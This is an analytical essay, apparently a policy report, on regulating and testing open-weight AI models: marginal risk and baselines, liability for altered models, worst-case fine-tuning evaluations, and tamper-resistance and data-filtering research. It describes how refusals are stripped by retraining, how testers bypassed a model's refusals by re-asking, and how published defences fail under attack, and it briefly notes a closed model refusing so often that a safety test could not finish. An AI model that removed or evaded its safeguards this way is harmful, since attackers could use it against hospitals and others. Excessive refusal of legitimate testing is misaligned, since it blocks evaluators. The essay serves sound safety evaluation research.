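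Mike Masnick made the most detailed criticism in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). He argued that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, cracking down on distillation adds nothing to safety and only holds back cheaper rivals. He also warned that compulsory testing can become a formality that only the largest companies can afford. He compared Amodei's doubts about openness to old fears about open-source software, and said that people found and fixed flaws in that software sooner because the code was public.

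Masnick's criticism of the crackdown on distillation is half right. Amodei proposed the crackdown mainly to slow a rival state, which testing for misuse would not do, so Masnick faulted it for failing at something that was not its main purpose. But the crackdown would also protect Anthropic's sales, and Amodei did not address that. The comparison with software is weaker. Openness helps people repair faults in the published program, but the worry with a model like Harrier is that it finds faults in other people's programs, which its users cannot patch.

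In mid-August, Amodei responded on X to the charge of regulatory capture. According to Kahn, Amodei wrote that many of the rules Anthropic had favoured exempted companies with low revenue or training costs, or covered only the most advanced models. Sacks replied that a regulator would create long queues for model approval and handicap the United States against China. Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation. He noted that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, even though large chains probably find compliance easier.

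The evidence for capture is mixed. Anthropic has no open-weight models, so restrictions on them would do it little harm. One of Axios' unnamed sources said that leading laboratories or their allies bring the administration a proposal to ban open models every three to five months, though the account does not name the laboratories. On the other hand, the testing rule would cover Claude, and exemptions would spare most small developers, though not a small company that built a highly capable model, which is the competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear.

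The other side had interests too, so motives are a poor guide to who was right. Forlini (2026) notes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that open models create customers for Nvidia's chips and lower costs for firms such as Replit, which builds products on other companies' models. OpenAI may have wanted to keep the government from deciding which models companies can offer.

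### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

Some of the disagreement was about facts. People can find out whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers, at least for a particular model and kind of attack, and they can measure what a safety test costs and whether it drives out small developers. Amodei wanted rigorous testing before release to answer such questions, but testing a model can't answer all of them. Even if testers find that Harrier can break into a hospital network in two days, they still won't know how quickly hospitals will install the patches.

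Other parts of the disagreement would remain even if all the facts were known. Two people might agree that a release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster and would save small businesses billions, and still disagree about whether to allow it. Sacks wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks himself considers it "too powerful to centralize". That disagreement is partly factual, about whether a few powerful companies or many unsupervised users are more likely to do serious harm. The rest is about which harm is worse, and whether people should have to accept protection from a company they did not choose.

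The parties also disagree about who should have to prove their case while the facts are unknown. The signatories want demonstrated harm before restrictions, while Amodei wants tests before release. The signatories' rule works well for ordinary software, because a company can correct a mistake after it causes trouble. But if a published model could help someone start a pandemic, the first demonstrated harm might be the pandemic itself. Amodei's rule can delay harmless models if officials set the threshold for testing too low.

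### Who is responsible when someone alters the model?

One proposal from the July debate would hold both developers and users responsible. In *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026), the founder of Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, argues that people should answer for the choices they controlled. The developer controls training, testing and release. A repository controls the checks it makes on files and what it tells people about their origin. Whoever builds a product controls which data and tools the model can reach and whether a human must approve its actions. Users control whether they deliberately misuse the model.

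Buytaert wants each regulation to apply to whoever can prevent the harm it addresses. Governments already set safety standards for cars, license drivers, and in many American states hold a bar liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. He would block a release only if there were clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

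The principle is harder to apply when someone modifies a model. Suppose Harrier's developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and then publishes its weights. A stranger removes the refusals and uploads the altered copy to a repository, and a gang uses that copy to shut down a hospital. The gang is plainly responsible, and so is the stranger if the purpose of the change was obvious. The repository's operators share the blame if they knew what the copy was for and left it up.

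The developer still bears some responsibility, even though it had lost control by then, because it controlled the release and could foresee what followed. People routinely strip refusals from open models. Buytaert himself accepts that publishing a catastrophic model could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. If the developer released Harrier without testing a version that had lost its refusals, it neglected the one precaution still entirely within its control.

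Foreseeing misuse isn't enough to make a developer responsible, though. Lark's developer can foresee that someone will retrain the model to write scam emails, but dozens of free models would do that job as well or better. Buytaert says the Drupal project is not to blame when someone runs a fraudulent website on its software, and Lark's case is similar. Harrier is different because it supplies a skill that the gang did not have and could not easily get elsewhere. The developer's share of responsibility should therefore depend on what it controlled, what it could foresee, and how much its release added to what the gang could already do.

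The principle works less well as a plan for prevention. Approval steps, access limits and activity logs can stop a careless company's AI agent from deleting a database, but they won't stop the gang, which builds its own agent and sets the permissions itself. The developer of an open-weight model also never meets the people who download it, unlike a bartender, who can see that a customer is drunk. Preventing deliberate attacks therefore depends mostly on the decision whether to release the model, and Buytaert sets a high bar for withholding it. He defines catastrophe as mass casualties or comparably systemic harm, so a run of extortion attacks on hospitals might not qualify. The victims could then be left with a claim against a gang that nobody can find.

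Developers of closed models control who may use a model and which requests it refuses, so they should also answer for those decisions, including when they leave a hospital's security staff without help during an attack. When a government orders a model offline, as the US government did in June 2026, it should answer for the effects on people who lose access.

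## What should a model's added risk be compared with?

A gang that uses Harrier to attack a hospital could perhaps have attacked one without it. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds. It equals the risk once the weights are public minus the risk in a baseline where people have only the models and tools that would otherwise be available. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) contrast marginal risk with absolute risk, which is the total, and consider marginal risk easier to measure. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate the total reliably, but testers can give people the same task with and without a model and compare the results.

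Without a baseline, researchers can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. This is less alarming given that the same information is on public websites.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted a method from computer security into six steps for assessing one kind of misuse at a time. One of their examples was the automated search for software flaws, which is also Harrier's speciality. Their assessments describe the situation in early 2024.

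The assessor starts by defining the threat, including whether the attacker would be a lone hacker, a small group or a state, and what resources they would have.

The second step is to describe the risk without open models, which was already considerable. An attacker needs only one usable flaw out of all those a defender has to guard against. Attackers had also long used fuzzers (programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks) and free toolkits such as Metasploit.

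The third comparison is with existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, use tools to find flaws in their own systems, and pay outsiders who report bugs.

In the fourth step, the assessor looks for evidence that open models add to this risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had automated the search for software flaws with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools ran on open models. A closed model would not necessarily have been safer, because its provider can monitor customers' requests, but an attacker and a security engineer may send the same one.

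The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend against any new risk. Defense looked promising, since researchers had used language models to improve a popular fuzzing tool, and Google had built them into its malware scanner. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Based on these assumptions, they judged the marginal risk to be low.

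Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent and reached the opposite result, that the marginal risk was considerable. Photoshop could already produce these images, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated more than 100,000 of them. But people could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and anyone could then run that model on a laptop. There were already victims, and plausible defences looked hard to build.

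The cyber verdict is out of date, and the division into steps makes it easy to see where. The fourth answer no longer holds, because Anthropic's testers have got working attacks out of GLM-5.3. Although these were only tests, an assessor in 2026 could hardly call the marginal risk low just because nobody had yet documented a successful criminal attack. The assumptions in the sixth step also need checking again for each new model.

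Few studies complete all six steps. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven published analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but they were not enough on their own to show an increase in risk. The framework's designers acknowledge that it covers only known kinds of risk and includes no way to weigh the risk against the benefits of release or the drawbacks of withholding a model. It can therefore inform a decision about a model but is not a sufficient basis for one.

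### The same model against different baselines

Suppose that a gang needs a month to break into a hospital network with web search and ordinary hacking tools, and two days with Harrier. With the best open model already available, it would need five days. Suppose also that a rival company's closed model has caught up with Harrier. The time that Harrier saves the gang then depends on the comparison:

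| Baseline | Time the gang needs without Harrier | Time Harrier saves |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and ordinary tools | 30 days | 28 days |
| Best model already open | 5 days | 3 days |
| Best closed model, if the gang gets past its safeguards | 2 days | None |
| Best closed model, if its safeguards hold | 5 days, because the gang falls back on the open model | 3 days |

All four rows are correct, and a developer who wanted to publish Harrier could pick the third. The relevant baseline for a release decision is what likely attackers could actually get if the developer kept the weights private. A closed model belongs in that baseline only to the extent that attackers can get past its safeguards, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that attackers can't.

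In early biology studies described in the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), people with a 2023 chatbot and people with only the internet found information about bioweapons at similar rates, so the chatbots added little to web search. By August 2025, models had improved a great deal. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on troubleshooting and the practical know-how of laboratory work. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models in the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Gpt-oss-120b therefore added very little compared with the other open models, but all of them may have added a lot compared with what a novice could do with a search engine.

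Two models with equal scores are not always substitutes. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which a second risky model leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged. Attackers must know about the first model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Hardware is an obvious obstacle to switching. A model that matched Kimi K3's scores but ran on a single desktop machine would give many more people the same ability.

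Developers have not settled on a common baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. In the safety frameworks that Williams and colleagues reviewed in October 2025, Amazon's example of a baseline was internet search, while Microsoft's included the open-weight models then available. The same model could therefore add too much risk by Amazon's baseline but not by Microsoft's. Meta reserved its highest risk level for a model without which a catastrophe "would not occur". Taken literally, that would keep two equally dangerous models out of the highest level if either could enable the catastrophe without the other.

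### How far open models trail closed ones

The wider the gap between the best open and closed models, the more the choice between those two baselines matters. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of this gap in hacking ability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for the earlier closed models that had performed about as well.

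The first part of the study consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were suitable for a technically minded person without security training, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

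In the second part, the models had to carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. One network imitates a company with about 20 machines. An intruder has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model even when it was new.

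AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months. It had measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper at the developers' advertised prices:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One long run on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
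| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

These prices affect marginal risk even where the models are equally capable. On the tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved reliably, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro's refusals would also do little to stop the attacker, since they were occasional and AISI got around them by asking again.

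The study's results apply only to hacking, and it has other limits. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It had fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as the weaker evidence. It also paid other companies for the computing to run the open models, so real costs may differ from the advertised ones.

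A lag in months also leaves out how much models improved in that time. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI cautions that its result does not predict when open models will match them. Kimi K3, an open model released soon afterwards, did not match them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on the hacking test ExploitBench, against K3's 32%. K3 therefore extended what open models could do without going beyond what closed models could already do.

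### When small steps add up

Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the existing risk by no more than 10%, and ten successive models each raise it by the full 10%. All ten pass, but each becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the increases multiply and the risk ends up at 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times its original level. The rule would have blocked a single model that raised the risk that far, because the increase would be about sixteen times the limit.

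Hacking scores followed a similar pattern in the summer of 2026. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored modestly higher than GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 beat K3 by a larger margin. By Z.AI's figures, these two gains raised the best score for an open-weight model by 30 points in ten weeks. Risk does not rise in proportion to test scores, but anyone who compared each model only with its predecessor would have missed the size of the change.

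*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this objection furthest. A developer whose next model would add too much risk can add the same amount by releasing several smaller improvements instead. And if ten companies each add 1% a month, total risk grows by about 10% a month. The post also argues that a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic is not morally excused because another laboratory is just as careless.

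A commenter on the post gave an example in which the marginal risk looks small although the total risk is enormous. In it, several developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and a 10% chance of making it safe enough not to, and the first such AI built determines whether everyone dies. With two developers, the chance that everyone dies is 86.4%. With three it is 89.3%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The example concerns AI that escapes control, not people who misuse downloaded weights, but the same arithmetic applies wherever one source of danger is enough to cause the harm.

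The example also shows why adding up risks can exaggerate the total, as the post acknowledges in a footnote. If either of two models would have enabled an attack, releasing the second does not double the risk. Defences also change. If hospitals and software companies reduced the remaining risk by 9% between releases, they would roughly cancel out each 10% rise. Whether small increases add up therefore depends on whether defenders keep pace, which comparing two models can't show.

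Competition could speed up the accumulation. By Williams and colleagues' count, at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 took competitors' models into account. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. It could do so only if it announced the change, kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even with these conditions, the least careful company can lower the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

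### Keeping the total in view

One option is to compare it with a fixed ceiling. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* argued that companies or regulators must fix a tolerable level of risk before they assess marginal risk, or they may approve an unacceptably dangerous model through a series of small increases in risk. Other industries have such ceilings. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* recounts, American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe nearly that precisely, so AI developers mostly use limits on what a model can do as a stand-in for limits on risk.

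A ceiling can also be unfair to developers. If nine developers have each added 10% to the risk and a tenth would exceed the ceiling, the tenth has to withhold a model that is no riskier than the earlier nine, which remain available.

European transport regulators compare new systems with existing ones and avoid the upward drift. Their principle, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the standard can only stay level or improve. AI developers could not simply copy the rule, because a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new open model joins all the earlier ones, which people can still download.

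Another approach is to fix the baseline at a certain date and compare every new model with, say, the technology of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found developers inconsistent about whether they used this kind of baseline or one that included the most dangerous models already available, and it recommends that they state which they use. A fixed date shows how much risk has accumulated since then. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that a static standard could hold a company back while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It can also lead to pointless refusals to release models, because a model that adds a great deal to what people could do in 2023 may add nothing to what they can already do.

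Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the general growth in capabilities has changed the right threshold for release. They would also scale scrutiny to a model's distance from the closed frontier, with the most intensive testing and outside audits for an open model that surpasses it and only light checks for one well below it. This saves effort, but it again measures risk against a moving baseline. If the frontier advances quickly, a model well below next year's frontier could be more dangerous than one at this year's, and a model like Harrier would one day qualify for light checks while remaining just as useful to a gang. The periodic review would have to catch this. A single developer is poorly suited to do that review, because it knows most about its own models and has an incentive to regard its own contribution to the overall risk as small.

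No single baseline is enough. A model should be compared with the best substitute attackers can already get when the question is whether withholding it would protect anyone. Comparison with a fixed date is better for judging whether the total risk has become intolerable. If the total is already intolerable but a model adds almost nothing to it, withholding that model will not help much, and the effort is better spent on defences. But the comparison with the fixed date should make everyone more careful about the next model that does add risk.

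### From consensus to "one approach"

American officials based a policy on marginal risk in 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI had called for a report on models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, wrote it and published its recommendations on 30 July (NTIA, 2024).

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller models or other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation. The agency applied the same conditions to benefits. It wanted to avoid treating open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits, but it added that the existence of other unsafe systems did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open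 one.

The evidence available in 2024 could not meet this standard. NTIA found it insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. The agency advised the government not to restrict the open models of the time, but to collect and evaluate evidence, be ready to act on it, and preserve the option to restrict certain classes of weights later. This was reasonable for the models of 2024, but NTIA itself noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a model is too dangerous to release might arrive only after its release.

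At the time, most commenters to NTIA agreed with a marginal approach, and in January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus in its favour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more reserved. It calls marginal risk "one approach", says it is complex in practice, and warns that small increases can compound into a large one. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. The 2026 report nevertheless insists that developers evaluate a model's risks before they publish its weights, including with tests that account for what a malicious user could do by fine-tuning it.

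## How can a model be tested before its weights are published?

A developer can test a hosted model in the form customers will use. But people who download a model can remove its safeguards and train it further in the skill that worried the developer, so testing the model as released gives only a lower bound on what it could be made to do.

A model that refuses to answer dangerous questions can score far below what it is capable of. One of OpenAI's tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored roughly zero because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI retrained a copy to comply and to do well at biology, the copy outscored the experts.

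In worst-case testing, the testers act as a capable adversary would. They modify the model, measure what the modified version can do, and judge the release by that version. Tse and colleagues call this a necessary step before an open-weight release. It comes much closer than an ordinary test to showing the most the model can be made to do, though a more skilled or better-funded adversary might still get more out of the weights. It requires full access to the model, so before publication only the developer, or someone the developer gives access, can do it.

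### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The most complete published example is the study that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the study's two questions: whether an adversary could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's safety framework also tracks AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues, who ran the study, left it out because the model was not close to that threshold and a little extra training was unlikely to change this.

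OpenAI made one version that almost never refused and performed as well as before on general tests. It then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, using its best training methods. It compared them with o3, a closed OpenAI model it had already judged to be below "High". In biology, it also compared them with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

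| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Average of four outside biology tests | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
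| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Level: both scored 0% | Not compared |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, provided the outside biology tests. Even the modified model did worse than the human experts at finding errors in protocols.

Extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and dropped promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for a patient attacker searching public code, but not for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

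OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in either area, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI meant to publish. Wallace and colleagues concede that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, but they judged the added risk small, and OpenAI published the weights.

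OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models for the comparison, so it underestimated what an adversary could do with them and probably overstated the lead of gpt-oss. Correcting this flaw would likely strengthen the conclusion, but other weaknesses count against it. The training data for the modified versions was small and contained no examples of previously unknown software flaws, the software around the model was simple, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task. These weaknesses matter more for the first question, how dangerous the modified model was in itself, than for the comparison with its rivals.

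OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticise the method. METR (2025), a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR regarded six as urgent and was satisfied with how OpenAI handled five of them. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as "High". OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process and has thresholds fixed in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not reveal those thresholds, even to METR.

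METR could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether to release the model. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises the release decision more broadly, because OpenAI measured risk against a changing baseline, relied on its internal framework and had no external oversight. The criticism about oversight holds despite METR's review, because METR could advise OpenAI but could not stop the release.

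OpenAI's measurements are more convincing than its rule for deciding on release. An outsider can follow what the company tested and why it thought the added risk was small, but cannot tell what score would have led it to keep the weights private.

### Which attacker should the testers imitate?

OpenAI's results depend on the attacker it had in mind. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. METR, which had urged OpenAI to state this assumption, notes that the assumption excludes cases such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and publishes the result for others to build on.

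Developers often describe potential attackers only vaguely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that they describe each one by six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. For Harrier, one profile might be a gang with a single good programmer, $20,000 and a month. Another might be a state agency with hundreds of staff and years to work. Harrier could be decisive for the gang but only slightly useful to the agency.

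The taxonomy is based on a practice in medicine, where researchers commit to a plan of analysis before a trial begins. A developer that describes possible attackers before testing can't decide afterwards that the relevant one had too little money or skill to succeed.

Attacker profiles can mislead if testers assume that each attacker works alone. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like the developer's own. A release reaches all four groups at once, and they can share modified versions with each other. Tests with novices should therefore use the kind of modified model that a better-equipped group would probably share.

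### What has been tested since

Few other developers have tested their models as OpenAI did. In July 2025, shortly before the gpt-oss release, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for dangerous abilities with the safeguards removed. Transformer reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of the gpt-oss release, without comparable evaluations.

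The open models of 2026 are much stronger, and most of the public evidence about them comes from outsiders. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on hacking and on biology that could be used for both medicine and weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model was a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and that it refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

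A worst-case test measures what a model can do once an attacker removes its refusals, and how much it would improve with further training in hacking or virology. If a model refuses nothing, testing the release version already covers the first part, but not the second. Outside testers evaluated GLM-5.3 only after its release.

Extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but someone has to run the same test on these models to find out how much it would improve them. Gpt-oss failed mainly because it was bad at long tasks in general. GLM-5.3 has evidently overcome some of that weakness, since it completed three of Irregular's multi-step attacks. Specialised training might therefore improve it more than it improved gpt-oss, or it might improve it less, because Z.AI had already trained it heavily on security tasks.

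Z.AI may now run worst-case tests. Its staff helped write the framework under which such tests are necessary, but it appeared in November 2026, three months after the release of GLM-5.3.

### Does the protection last?

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model can add safeguards and test again. For an open-weight model, the second test has to measure tamper resistance, which is how much work it takes to undo the safeguards.

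Early claims about tamper resistance were too optimistic. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented TAR as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks its inventors tried. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later tested 21 models, some ordinary and others protected by TAR or one of four other defences. They tried nine types of tampering on each model, searched for the most effective settings, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for full and convincing help. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against them.

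The main comparison covered refusals in models of up to 8 billion weights, not whether the models had dangerous knowledge to share. But it gives a good reason to distrust durability tests that inventors run on their own defences. An earlier review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that defenders often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while the best defences last only several hundred steps when other people attack them.

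Fragile refusals matter more in larger models. Dombrowski and colleagues measured what they call the safety gap, the difference in dangerous capability between a model as shipped and the same model without its safeguards. They estimate this capability by multiplying two scores:

*effective dangerous capability* = *accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects* × *share of harmful requests the model complies with*

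Suppose that a small model answers 30% of questions correctly and a large one 75%, and that both comply with 10% of harmful requests as released and 90% once their refusals are removed. If capability is measured as accuracy multiplied by compliance, removing the refusals raises the small model's capability from 3% to 27%, a gap of 24 points, and the large model's from 7.5% to 67.5%, a gap of 60 points. Compliance rises equally in both models, but the gap is larger for the large model because it answers more questions correctly.

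Dombrowski and colleagues found this widening in practice in two model families, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, whose members range from 0.5 to 405 billion weights. Their measure is crude, because multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for laboratory work, and multiplying the scores assumes that a model is as accurate on requests it should refuse as on harmless questions. Still, the finding means that a reassuring test of the shipped version is less informative for larger models.

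### Leaving the knowledge out

Removing dangerous material before training avoids having to hide what the model knows. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts about hazardous biology. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. A more selective version, which sent suspect texts to a second check, used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

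The filtered models did poorly on questions about hazardous biology but matched the other models on unrelated subjects. They substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) about hazardous biology, more than ten times what defences added after the original training could withstand. But none of the defences in the study, alone or combined, held when an attacker both retrained the model and gave it documents to consult.

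OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous biology from the training data and roughly halved the amount drawn from several biological datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Casper and colleagues infer that the results of filtering depend on how developers do it. They add that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for habits such as toxicity, or for very narrow topics. It is unclear whether it can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A filter that removed knowledge of software flaws from Harrier would also make it useless to the hospital's security staff.

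In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) filtered documents on an unwanted subject out of the training data, then used some of them at regular intervals during training to push the model away from that subject. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in and measured how much medical text an adversary needed to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. For their largest model, with about a billion weights, the adversary needed 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after the new method, about twenty times as many. For the smallest, the new method only tripled the amount needed, so it seems to work better in larger models.

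Two million tokens is still very little text, about one ten-thousandth of what was used to train that model. The numbers are also hard to compare with the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood, because the two studies used different subjects, model sizes and definitions of failure. One measured whether the model could predict medical text as well as before, and the other whether it could answer questions about hazardous biology. Outsiders therefore learn little from the number of tokens a protection survived unless the developer also reports what counted as breaking it.

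Filtering also keeps the knowledge from legitimate researchers. Researchers at the company AE Studio, working with others from Anthropic, try to separate the knowledge instead in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). They add a small module to the network for each sensitive field. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared core learns only part of the time. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of the model's ability in virology. The developer could publish the core for everyone and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted virologists.

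Researchers tested a model of 800 million weights with deletable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With a module deleted, the model performed much like one that had never seen the data, and was about as resistant to retraining. A single training run produced every combination of modules, while filtering the training data would have needed a separate run for each of the five versions compared. Deleting modules also worked better than filtering when half the training data had no labels marking sensitive texts. The filtered models kept 0.85 of the unwanted ability and the modular one 0.60, where 1 is the ability of a model trained on everything.

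The pattern held in models with up to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues do not know whether it holds for frontier models, or whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their simulated attacker also had only half a million tokens. None of these studies tested a model with more than 6.9 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has about four hundred times as many.

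If the results hold for large models, they would change the decision about release, because a developer could publish most of a model's abilities and withhold a few. The developer would have to plan for this early, since neither a filter nor a module can be added to a finished model. It might also discover that a filter is faulty only at the end of an expensive training run.

### Proportional evaluation

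Testing costs money, and the developer of Lark, the small model that summarises medical notes, shouldn't have to hire a team to attack it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes weighing what a test would reveal against the burden it imposes. Testers would begin with cheap methods such as multiple-choice questions. If a model scores low enough, they can rule out elevated risk and stop. This would clear Lark in an afternoon, but Harrier would score too high to rule out elevated risk and would need harder tests.

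In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND in May, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) use "proportional" to mean that the tests match the risks of open release. They argue that most existing practice was designed for closed models and misses the risks particular to downloadable ones. They set out four criteria for evaluations that account for those risks, numbered PE1 to PE4, and checked 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against these criteria. Most families met none of the criteria, and only one met all four.

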